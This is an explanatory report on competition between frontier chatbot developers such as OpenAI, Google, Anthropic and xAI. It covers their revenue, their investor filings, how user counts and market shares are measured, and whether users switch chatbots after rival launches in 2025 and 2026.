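# Competition between chatbot developers: its effects on product decisions, user growth and safety testing

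## Who is competing, and for what?

General-purpose chatbots are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, such as drafting a letter, correcting code or explaining a tax form. Each runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from a vast amount of text. Only a few companies, known in the industry as frontier developers, train models at or near the best capability available, and most of them offer the public a chatbot. They have competed openly for users since OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT in November 2022.

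Chatbot developers clearly compete, but the effects are harder to establish because companies seldom say they made a decision in response to a competitor. Claims that competition led to a lower price, a more flattering chatbot or a shorter safety test mostly rest on leaked memos, unnamed staff or two events happening close together.

### The companies and their routes to users

| Developer | Chatbot | Main routes to the public |
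|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Its own website and apps |
| Google | Gemini | Its own app, Google Search, Android phones |
| Anthropic | Claude | Its own website and apps; other companies' software |
| Meta | Meta AI | WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook; its own app |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Grok | The social network X; its own app |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Its own app; model files that anyone can download |
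| ByteDance | Doubao | Its own app, with promotion on the video app Douyin |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Its own app, with links to Alibaba's shopping services; model files that anyone can download |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the Chinese developers DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba compete for consumers there largely with other Chinese companies. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's downloadable models compete everywhere, because a firm in any country can run them on its own machines.

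A company that already owns a search engine, a phone system or a social network can put a chatbot in front of people who never went looking for one. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that when Google released its Gemini 3 model in November 2025, it put the model into products with billions of users on the first day. OpenAI had no such product and had to get people to visit a new site or install a new app. xAI has the social network X, which it acquired in March 2025. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026.

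By the autumn of 2026 the companies were also competing over agents, which act on a user's behalf and need less prompting. On 29 September OpenAI answered Meta's virtual assistant, Muse, with Dots, which Oreskovic (2026) describes as a direct competitor in *OpenAI fights Muse with Dots*. Users give a Dot tasks by text message or through the workplace chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams, so here OpenAI too relies on apps that people already have open.

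### How the rivalry began

In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic, a company that would put AI safety at the centre of its work. The *Financial Times* journalist Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, says that this split led to something like a race to build ever more powerful models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the boom in generative AI might have come later without the two companies' rivalry. Both claims may well be right, but they depend on what would have happened otherwise, so no one can check them as directly as a release date.

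OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That December, Google declared a "code red", an internal order to move staff and computing power to one urgent priority. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Search. Google was hardly behind in research, since its own staff had invented the transformer, the design underlying modern large language models, but it had no product it was willing to release. Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later if OpenAI had not gone first, and that the public would not then have accepted it from Google: "It still had a lot of issues at that time."

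This is unusually good evidence because a named executive is speaking on the record about a product his company had held back. Goldman lists the embarrassments that followed, including advice to eat glue and rocks from an AI feature in Search, but their link to the hurry of 2022 is inferred from timing, so the evidence does not establish that Google then released too early.

Three years later OpenAI declared a code red of its own, over Gemini 3. Gemini's new standing came partly from its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. When a developer releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card (sometimes called a model card) describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. A safety framework is the developer's standing written policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further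 or releases it. Because these documents are public, outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did for a given release.

### What more users are worth

The most obvious return is subscription revenue. When OpenAI (2026) announced a funding round on 31 March 2026, it reported more than 50 million subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, so about one user in eighteen was paying. The others cost money to serve, and advertising is one way to earn it back. OpenAI's advertising pilot reached an annual rate of over $100 million in less than six weeks, but this was less than half of one per cent of the company's revenue, which was then $2 billion a month. Google and Meta, which grew rich on advertising, have far more experience in the business. Anthropic has stayed out of it, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no plan to sell advertisements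 in the company's share-sale documents.

Users also supply data. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it gave investors before selling shares, says that Grok's development draws partly on what people post on X, so a fall in the number of X users, or in the quality of their posts, could set Grok back. Agents collect more personal data. A Dot learns its owner's preferences and remembers past conversations and decisions, and Oreskovic suggests that this data may be why OpenAI does not offer Dots in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

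Developers also compete for workplace customers. OpenAI told investors that "our consumer scale becomes the front door for enterprise usage," the idea being that people who use ChatGPT at home will want it at work. This is plausible, but the announcement doesn't include the number of contracts that began this way, and Anthropic has built a very large business without a large consumer base.

Finally, user growth helps to raise money, which matters to a company that spends more than it earns. OpenAI's March funding announcement lists its user milestones before its revenue. The round raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and by the end of September OpenAI was seeking another $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Weak growth can likewise make it harder to raise money. In June, Fortune (2026) described new doubts about OpenAI's growth after a report that it had missed some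 internal targets for revenue and users. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, replied that the company was meeting its objectives and faced a "vertical wall of demand".

### Consumers on one side, businesses and programmers on the other

A company can lead in one of these markets and trail in the other, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were in nearly opposite positions. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said of Claude, "It's just not competitive as a consumer AI platform," but acknowledged that it had a solid base among businesses. He thought Anthropic's share sale would show whether investors see AI as a consumer business or an enterprise one.

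The revenue figures support his account of the split. Businesses supplied a little over 40% of OpenAI's $2 billion in revenue in March, and everyone else supplied just under $1.2 billion. OpenAI expected the two shares to be equal by the end of the year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, by Rijo's account. It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a writer who follows the industry. Together, those figures imply roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic therefore began the year earning less per month than OpenAI reported for March, but by the summer it was earning well over twice that amount.

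OpenAI has also grown since March. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, names accelerating revenue and the consumer business as areas where OpenAI may look better than Anthropic. The figures therefore do not establish which company earns more now, but they do show that a developer can reach this size without winning the competition for the general public.

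The company got there mainly through large customers. According to the research firm Sacra's summary of the company's figures for the twelve months to September 2026, some 11,900 customers who each spent $100,000 or more brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. The average was about $2.2 million a year for a large customer and $230 for a small one. Net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that the customers the company had a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, an increase that a count of users would not show.

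This second contest is mainly for programmers. Anthropic sells them Claude Code and OpenAI sells them Codex, tools that write and change software with limited supervision. Codex had more than 2 million weekly users in March 2026, five times as many as three months before. That is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's audience, but OpenAI called Codex a flagship and planned to merge it with ChatGPT and a browser into a single "superapp".

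The two markets probably reward different behaviour in a chatbot. A company that earns its money from subscriptions and advertising has a reason to care how often people come back and how long they stay, while one that earns it from large firms has more reason to care whether the code its chatbot writes runs. Most developers want both kinds of customer and train the same underlying models for both, so the pressures are hard to separate.

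### What the companies tell investors about their rivals

An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a prospectus, usually on a form called the S-1, that sets out its finances and the risks to its business. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October, and OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, according to AFP's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026). Companies are legally liable for what they say in a prospectus, which makes it better evidence than a keynote speech. But lawyers list every danger they can think of to protect the company from later lawsuits, so a warning in a prospectus is poor evidence that the danger is likely. The passages on market size also need careful reading, because they are meant to sell shares.

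*SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026) quotes a line from SpaceX's filing that calls Grok "among the fastest-advancing frontier models relative to peers" and names those peers as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is a claim about speed of improvement, so it could be true even of a model that started behind. In the risk section, SpaceX says it has historically outperformed certain competitors in rockets and satellite internet, but it makes no such claim for AI. It concedes that some AI rivals have more money, more technical resources and better access to data, and that it has few AI customers compared with some of them. It also warns that rivals may copy its models by distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. It foresees lower prices, lost customers and a smaller market share as consequences.

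In the same filing, SpaceX estimates the total market for its AI business at $26.5 trillion. Consumer subscriptions make up about $760 billion of that, assuming that everyone on Earth aged ten or over pays an average of $12 a month. Digital advertising adds $600 billion. Business applications account for $22.7 trillion, or about 86% of the total, but that figure is an outside estimate of the entire digital economy, including cloud services and devices, and should not be read as a forecast of AI sales. SpaceX's AI unit, which includes X, had actual revenue of only $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

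Companies described as racing each other can also buy a great deal from one another. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX, a competitor, $1.25 billion a month for computing power, a contract Axios counted among the brighter spots in the filing. A single quarter's payments would come to more than four times what X and Grok's developer earned together. By Rijo's count, Anthropic also owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three resell Anthropic's models, so Google profits from Claude while its own Gemini competes with it.

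OpenAI has not published a prospectus. In June, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that the company was considering delaying its IPO in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation. In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). OpenAI's closest thing to a statement on competition is its March funding announcement, which mentions rivals only to show OpenAI's lead. According to the announcement, ChatGPT gets six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. The announcement has no section on risks, though it was not required to have one.

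Anthropic is the oddest of the three cases. It is a public benefit corporation, and it states on the opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. These include competition, as they would for any company, but Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells.

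According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI speed up its own AI research, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He also takes the company's filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow its development of more powerful models only if the rest of the industry does the same. This is one critic's summary, and a company seeking investors has a strong incentive to assure them that it will not fall behind on purpose. Still, developers that warn of catastrophe rarely state in a legal document that they must keep pace with their competitors.

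## How many people use each chatbot?

OpenAI said in early December 2026 that about 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week. Google had said in October that more than 1 billion people used the Gemini app each month. Nobody outside the two companies can check these figures directly. They also do not show how far ahead ChatGPT is, because one is weekly and the other is monthly.

The table lists the developers' own counts. Most of those for ChatGPT are in TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) has the latest, which OpenAI gave at a press briefing on 2 December. *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (Li, 2025) covers Gemini up to October 2025, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026)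 covers most of the time since. The remaining figures, including those for Meta AI and Grok, are in The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Anthropic had published no count for Claude by mid-October.

| Month | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users | Other chatbots, monthly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | | |
| October 2024 | | 90 million | |
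| February 2025 | 400 million | | |
| March 2025 | | 350 million | |
| May 2025 | | | Meta AI: 1 billion |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 650 million | |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 750 million | |
| March 2026 | | | Grok: 117 million |
| May 2026 | | 900 million | |
| July 2026 | | 950 million | |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 1 billion | |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | | |
| October 2026 | | Over 1 billion | |
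| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | | |

The two earliest Gemini figures became public through court documents, but the companies chose when to release most of the others. According to The News in Data, Google updates its count at earnings calls and OpenAI at product events, while Meta has given no total for Meta AI since May 2025.

### Weekly and monthly users

Someone who asks a chatbot a single question on 3 May counts as a monthly user for May but as a weekly user for only one week. A chatbot's monthly count is therefore never smaller than a weekly count from the same month, and it can be much larger if people use the chatbot only occasionally. When both companies reached a billion users in August 2026, ChatGPT almost certainly had the larger audience, because its figure counted weekly users and the other company's counted monthly users.

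Reports of user numbers can easily leave out the period they cover. In its October earnings release, Google reported "one billion users" for Gemini, but it specified only in the accompanying presentation that these were monthly users. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) repeated the figure without specifying a period.

Google's earnings documents don't give the number of daily Gemini users, as Rijo points out, but Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors in July that the app's daily users had tripled in a year. Monthly users grew more slowly. The app had 350 million in March 2025 and 650 million that October, so the July 2025 figure was presumably between the two, and the 950 million of July 2026 is between 1.5 and 2.7 times as many. If daily users tripled over the same year, the typical Gemini user was opening the app on more days than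 before.

Sensor Tower, a firm that sells estimates of app usage, put ChatGPT's monthly audience at about 1.1 billion people in May 2026. OpenAI's most recent figure at the time was 900 million weekly users. If both numbers are right, about four in five of the people who use ChatGPT in a month also use it in any given week.

### The late billion

OpenAI had hoped ChatGPT would reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to press reports about its internal plans. In the weeks after Google released Gemini 3 that November, ChatGPT was still approaching 900 million, according to Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*. On 30 July 2026, Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю* relayed a report by the news site The Information, based on figures OpenAI had shared internally, that ChatGPT had almost reached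 a billion. OpenAI has since said that it did so in August, about seven months after the target date.

ChatGPT fell short of the target because its growth slowed when it needed to speed up. It added about 50 million weekly users a month between February and October 2025, 25 million a month over the next four months, and about 17 million a month from February to August 2026. These rates are rough, because companies tend to announce a round number some time after passing it. But even at 50 million a month, ChatGPT would have ended 2025 with about 950 million weekly users, still short of the target.

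Google had a lower target and passed it early. Li mentions a report that Pichai wanted Gemini to have 500 million users by the end of 2025, and the app had 650 million by October. TNW names Gemini and cheaper Chinese models among the reasons for OpenAI's delay, but different growth rates alone don't establish that Gemini took users from ChatGPT.

### What does the 1.2 billion include?

ChatGPT's reported audience then rose by 200 million between August and late September, twice the increase of the previous six months. Either a large number of people joined at once or OpenAI had started to count more broadly. In September OpenAI referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", and "collective" could mean several products added together.

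That summer, when OpenAI first announced that its models reached "more than one billion active users", it did not say whether the figure was weekly or monthly. CTV News explained that it covered all of OpenAI's interfaces, including Codex and ChatGPT Work, which connects to other applications.

Most of the later statements, however, are about ChatGPT itself. OpenAI's advertising announcement of 31 August, *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), reports "more than 1 billion weekly active users" for ChatGPT. In early November, Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying ChatGPT "has gone from one billion to 1.2" in two months. Faisal's December figure is also for ChatGPT.

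The other products are probably too small to make much difference. Codex had 2 million weekly users in March. Even if that number had grown tenfold by September and none of them also used ChatGPT, Codex would account for only a tenth of the extra 200 million. So most of the growth was probably real. It is still unclear whether OpenAI counts people who use its models through other companies' software, which the phrase about its models' reach would allow.

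Fry's timing doesn't quite fit OpenAI's figures. He described 100 million new users in each of two consecutive 30-day periods, which in November he placed in "the last two months". But OpenAI was already citing 1.2 billion users in late September and still cited about 1.2 billion in December. Rounding could hide a gain of several tens of millions over the autumn but not 200 million, so the pace Fry described had ended by the autumn.

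OpenAI's usage study *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts a person as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. It leaves out users under 18 and covers only individual plans. OpenAI gives no such definition when it announces round numbers. If the same rules applied, the billion would exclude every user known to be under 18 and everyone with a workplace account, which seems unlikely for a figure that OpenAI presents to investors.

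Counts of paying users have a similar problem, but here the change in definition is known. OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers in February and more than 100 million in December. Faisal notes that the February figure covered only consumer plans, while the December figure also includes business plans. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February. Including them brings the February total to about 59 million, so the number of paying users rose by roughly 70% rather than doubling. About one in twelve weekly users now pays.

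### Assistants inside other products

Counting users is even harder when a chatbot is built into a product people already use. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) covers the app, and Li interpreted the earlier figures as covering only the app and website, not Gemini's appearances elsewhere. Google separately counts users of AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, which Pichai said also had more than 1 billion monthly users. Adding the two figures would overstate the total, since a great many people must use both.

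Google also reported more than 100 million active Gemini users on iPhones and iPads. That is about a tenth of the total, so most of the rest presumably use Gemini on Android phones or the web.

Meta AI's billion users reach the assistant through WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook or a separate app. According to The News in Data, it reached a billion users 20 months after launch, compared with about 41 months for Gemini and 44 for ChatGPT. Unlike Meta's figure, ChatGPT's billion counts weekly users. Someone who taps the assistant in WhatsApp once, perhaps while looking for a contact, could count towards Meta's figure as much as someone who talks to it every day.

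The 117 million figure for Grok comes from SpaceX's prospectus. The News in Data notes that the prospectus doesn't explain how the company counts people who use Grok inside X.

### How outsiders estimate an app's audience

Sensor Tower, Similarweb, Apptopia and Comscore sell estimates of what people do on their phones and computers. They don't have access to OpenAI's or Google's servers, so they generally observe a sample of devices, called a panel, calculate what fraction of them opened an app during the month, and scale that fraction up to the whole population. They may also use other data, such as app store downloads.

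An estimate based on a panel of phones can be wrong if the panel's mix of phones differs from the country's. Suppose a country has 100 million phones, of which 30 million are iPhones and the rest are Android phones, and that 25% of iPhone owners and 15% of Android owners use ChatGPT. The true number of users is 18 million. If a firm has a panel of 50,000 phones, but 60% of them are iPhones, it will find that about 21% of its panel uses ChatGPT and, unless it corrects for the mix, report 21 million users. With a panel that large, chance alone would rarely shift the estimate by more than 0.4 million, so nearly all of the 3 million error comes from the mix of phones. A bigger panel with the same mix would not fix this. Firms correct for it by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but they can do so only for characteristics they know about.

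The samples are large, but they cover a tiny fraction of all use. The consultancy Bain used a Sensor Tower sample that contained just under 29 million ChatGPT prompts for June 2025. According to Ahrefs, a company that sells marketing software, ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July, or about 77 billion a month. The sample therefore covered roughly one message in 2,700.

Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026. Google announced 900 million that month, which is 36% more. Sensor Tower's panel may have too few Android phones, or too few phones from the countries where Gemini does best, which would lower its estimate for Gemini more than its estimate for ChatGPT. Or Google may count uses that a panel does not register as opening the app. Neither company has published enough to explain the gap. Google has an interest in reporting a large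 number, but it can see every account, so its figure isn't necessarily the less accurate one.

Panels also disagree with each other, often because they measure different things:

- **Mobile apps or all use.** Similarweb estimates that Claude's mobile app had 9 million monthly users in August 2025 and 157 million a year later, about 17 times as many. Sensor Tower had already put Claude at 245 million in May 2026. Similarweb's figure leaves out people who use Claude in a browser, which many office workers and programmers do. Graphite's *Five Percent* found that mobile apps account for 83% of AI use overall, but only 75% of monthly sessions in the United States, so the size of this gap depends on the country and probably on the chatbot.
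- **Which apps belong in the market.** In February, Fortune (2026) published Apptopia's estimate that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market had fallen from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's had risen from 14.7% to 25.2%. Sensor Tower had ChatGPT above 50% until January 2026. Both firms saw a decline, but they put the moment when ChatGPT lost its majority at different dates. Adding more apps to the comparison lowers every app's share, so this could happen even if the two firms agreed on ChatGPT's audience.
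- **People or prompts.** Comscore estimated shares of the prompts that Americans typed into seven assistants. By its count ChatGPT fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, and Gemini rose from 17% to 30%. A person who sends a hundred prompts weighs a hundred times as much in this measure as a person who sends one. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panel or a margin of error, as Rijo notes.

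Comscore's numbers also cover only the United States. The research group Epoch AI reports that ChatGPT has more than twice as many users in India. About 30% of internet users in rich countries were already using ChatGPT every week by mid-2025, so growth increasingly comes from elsewhere. OpenAI's own data show the fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia. An American panel is useful for studying the customers who are most likely to pay, but much less useful for assessing the worldwide totals that companies announce.

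### A share of apps, not of people

In June 2026 Sensor Tower reported that ChatGPT's share of the market had fallen below half for the first time. Hale (2026), in *The end of the AI honeymoon?*, reported that consumers were increasingly choosing Gemini, although ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users. The figures do not show that fewer than half of all chatbot users now use ChatGPT. *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives both the user counts and the shares for May, and dividing each count by its share gives the total used to calculate that share.

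| App | Monthly users | Share | Users divided by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | 46.4% | 2.37 billion |
| Gemini | 662 million | 27.7% | 2.39 billion |
| Claude | 245 million | 10.3% | 2.38 billion |

The three results agree almost exactly, so Sensor Tower evidently added up the audiences of all the apps and divided each app's audience by that total. Someone who uses ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude is counted three times in that total.

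The number of people is smaller than the apps' combined user count because some people use more than one. DataReportal's *Digital 2026*, which draws on data from 2025, concluded that well over 1 billion people used standalone AI tools each month and that the true figure might be around 1.5 billion. If 1.5 billion is right, the average person used about 1.6 of these apps, and ChatGPT reached 73% of all users. The number of people had probably grown by May 2026. If it had grown to 1.8 billion, ChatGPT would reach 61%. DataReportal's estimate also includes some 250 million people in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, so the proportion elsewhere would be higher. These percentages are a rough guide because they combine two sources with different methods, but ChatGPT would reach fewer than half of users only if the total exceeded 2.2 billion.

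Sensor Tower put every other assistant below 5% of the same total, which means fewer than about 120 million monthly users each. Grok, with 117 million, is just under that limit. The group also includes Meta AI, for which Meta claims a billion users, more than eight times the limit. Most of this difference probably comes from people who use the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook and never open the separate app. If Sensor Tower had added Meta's full billion to its total, ChatGPT's share would have been about a third.

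DeepSeek's share is also below 5%. IT之家 does not name ByteDance's Doubao or Alibaba's Qwen, and their usage can't safely be estimated from these shares. The shares are more useful for understanding competition outside mainland China.

Changing a single estimate can shift these shares considerably. If Google's figure of 900 million Gemini users replaces Sensor Tower's 662 million, the total rises to about 2.6 billion, ChatGPT's share drops to 42% and Gemini's rises to 34%. ChatGPT's lead then shrinks from nearly 19 percentage points to about 8. But if Sensor Tower misses the same fraction of every app's users, the shares are right even though all the counts are too low.

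### Losing share while gaining users

An app's share falls whenever the total grows faster than the app does. For example, ChatGPT's weekly users grew 125%, from 400 million in February 2025 to 900 million in February 2026, according to OpenAI. Over almost the same period, its share fell from 69.1% to 45.3%, according to Apptopia.

ChatGPT can gain users while losing market share if the whole market grows faster than it does. If its 400 million users made up 69.1% of the market, the market had about 580 million users, 180 million of them on other apps. If its 900 million users later made up 45.3%, the market had grown to almost 2 billion and the other apps to nearly 1.1 billion. ChatGPT gained 500 million users over that period, while its rivals gained 900 million from a much lower base. The exact numbers are unreliable because the calculation combines OpenAI's weekly user counts with another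 firm's market shares, but the general pattern fits Google's reports of Gemini's growth.

ChatGPT's share can fall without anyone leaving it. If 100 people use only ChatGPT, its share is 100%. If they all start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share falls to 50%, though it still has 100 users. They may well send ChatGPT fewer questions than before, but a count of users wouldn't measure that.

Comscore estimates that ChatGPT's share of American prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026. If that is right, the total number of prompts had to grow by 40% for ChatGPT's own number to stay level. Sensor Tower expected the time people spend in AI apps worldwide to rise from 17.2 billion hours in the first half of 2025 to about 36 billion in the first half of 2026, which works out to growth of about 36% every five months. If American prompts grew at a similar rate, ChatGPT received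 slightly fewer of them in June than in January. This comparison is loose, because it uses worldwide hours to estimate growth in American prompts. But it suggests that ChatGPT may have stopped growing in the United States in the first half of 2026, even as OpenAI's worldwide user count moved towards a billion.

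## Do users move when a rival launches something better?

Some users switch, but most people who try a second chatbot seem to keep the first. An app's user count doesn't show whether its new users left a rival, added a second chatbot or had never used one before. The ideal test would give a new product to some people at random and withhold it from others. Companies don't launch chatbots that way, so researchers compare the days before and after a launch, and other events in those days can distort the result.

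### DeepSeek, January 2025

DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart on 27 January 2025. Lee (2025), in *MMM*, used Sensor Tower's estimates and found that the app averaged more than eight times as many daily users between 22 and 28 January as in the week before. ChatGPT's daily users fell by 1%, while daily users rose for Gemini (by 38%), Perplexity, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

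These apps should have shrunk if DeepSeek had taken most of its users from them. News coverage probably drew people to chatbots in general. Reports of how little DeepSeek had spent on its model had just wiped nearly $1 trillion off the value of American shares. On 28 January, Gemini climbed to third place in the US App Store, its best rank until that September. DeepSeek's app was also free and available in China, where ChatGPT was not. China accounted for 11% of its downloads, more than any other country.

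Some ChatGPT users left for DeepSeek. Appfigures' *This Is What Users Really Think About DeepSeek, China’s ChatGPT Rival* found that 14% of DeepSeek's positive reviews mentioned switching from ChatGPT to save money, though people who write reviews may not be typical. ChatGPT's revenue soon recovered. Ariel (2025) reports in *ChatGPT's Revenue Thrives in the Face of Free Opposition from DeepSeek* that the app earned a record $2.59 million on 17 January, had a weaker second half of the month, and then set a new record of $2.63 million. Ariel thinks the news about DeepSeek hurt revenue somewhat between the two records.

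Web traffic over a longer period also suggests that DeepSeek mostly attracted new visits instead of taking them from rivals. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026), RAND's *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* tracked visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot sites from 135 countries. Visits to the Chinese sites rose by 460% in two months and their share of the total rose from 3% to 13%, yet visits to the American sites kept growing. DeepSeek didn't take visitors from other Chinese chatbots either. By August 2025, the Chinese share had fallen to about 7%.

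### Nano Banana, August and September 2025

On 26 August 2025 Google launched Nano Banana, an image editor in the Gemini app that can change a photograph while keeping the people in it recognisable. 9to5Google reported that the app had gained 23 million new users by 9 September, and Google credited the editor with attracting them.

Gemini's downloads jumped. *Gemini overtakes ChatGPT on App Store* gives Appfigures' estimates of 8.7 million downloads in August and 12.6 million in the first half of September. The article calls this a 45% increase, but it compares half a month with a whole one. Daily downloads roughly tripled.

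It is harder to tell how many of the 23 million Nano Banana brought in, since Google didn't publish a figure for an ordinary fortnight. Gemini's monthly audience grew by 300 million between March and October 2025, or about 20 million a fortnight. That is net growth, which differs from the number of new users because some people leave, but an app growing that quickly would have gained millions of users in early September anyway. Many schools and universities were also reopening at the time, and Google let anyone make or edit up to 100 images a day with the new tool for free.

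Pre-installation probably helped too. EMARKETER's *Nano Banana propels Gemini to top of iOS App Store downloads* notes that Gemini replaces Google's older assistant on the latest Samsung and Pixel phones, though not on every Android phone. Appfigures estimates 21.3 million downloads for August and the first half of September, fewer than the 23 million people who joined in two weeks of that period. Unless the estimates are too low, some newcomers must have used the website or a phone that already had the app. Notebookcheck describes the estimates as covering Apple's store. If so, many of the other newcomers may have downloaded the app on Android.

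### Gemini 3, November 2025

The Information used Sensor Tower's figures to explain why OpenAI declared a code red after Google released Gemini 3. Between August and November, visits to Gemini's website doubled, while visits to ChatGPT's rose by about 1%. Gemini's monthly users grew by roughly 30% to 346 million, and ChatGPT's by 5% to 810 million. But Gemini 3 was available for less than two weeks of that period, so most of the growth must have had other causes. ChatGPT also gained about 39 million users, compared with about 80 million for Gemini.

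According to Fortune, Gemini's website passed 2 billion monthly visits for the first time in January 2026. ChatGPT's web traffic fell for two months, then rose in January but stayed below its October peak. If Gemini 3 had caused the whole fall, traffic would probably have kept falling in January, when the model was still available. Holidays could explain both the dip and the recovery. OpenAI had also released a new model by then, which may have brought some people back. The remaining gap is consistent with some loss to Gemini, but website visits don't show where individual people went.

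Pichai called Gemini 3 a "positive driver" of growth. At about the same time, Google launched Nano Banana Pro, a new version of its image editor, which also went viral. The total number of Gemini users can't show which launch brought people in.

### Claude and the Pentagon, early 2026

Claude's sudden rise in February 2026 had more to do with politics than with a better product. On Friday 27 February, news broke that Anthropic would not partner with the Pentagon, and OpenAI announced its own deal the next day. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), which also uses Sensor Tower's estimates, reports that Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and a further 51% on the Saturday, doubling in two days. Gemini's rose by 9%. ChatGPT uninstalls nearly quadrupled on the Saturday, and on 2 March Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

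The close timing and the much smaller change at Gemini make this the clearest case of an event causing users to act. Yet ChatGPT's audience hardly shrank. Its daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, but Lee puts them only 2% below the previous week, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Claude's daily US users grew by about 27% over the three days to Sunday, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If that ratio also held in the United States, and every additional Claude user had stopped using ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.5% of its users.

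Claude was already rising in Apple's US store before the dispute. It climbed from 124th on 28 January to first on 28 February, and only a little over 20 of those places came in the final week. Advertising may have helped. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's US advertising spending in the first quarter of 2026 was almost 13 times what it had been a year earlier, and that OpenAI's was nine times its own year-earlier level.

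Claude also kept growing after the news had faded, though the whole market was growing too. 24matins' *Le règne de ChatGPT commence à s'éroder* (2026), a summary of Sensor Tower's June report, describes users as increasingly ready to change assistants and gives the Pentagon deal as an example. Publicity may have persuaded people to try Claude, but it is less likely to explain why they stayed. American Bazaar (2026) reports that Claude was approaching ChatGPT's user retention rate and had a strong reputation for productivity.

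### People who use more than one chatbot

Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 86% of American chatbot app users regularly used only one app in the second quarter of 2026, 11% used two, and 3% used three or more. Regular use meant opening an app at least five times in a month. Earlier in the year, Blacker's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) used a looser measure and found that about 20% used at least two apps. Both measures miss people who use their second chatbot in a browser.

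Surveys find much more overlap. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 85.7% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77.4% had used Gemini, so at least 63% must have used both. But 58.2% named ChatGPT as their main tool, while only 25.4% named Gemini. That means about two thirds of ChatGPT's users relied on it most, compared with a third of Gemini's.

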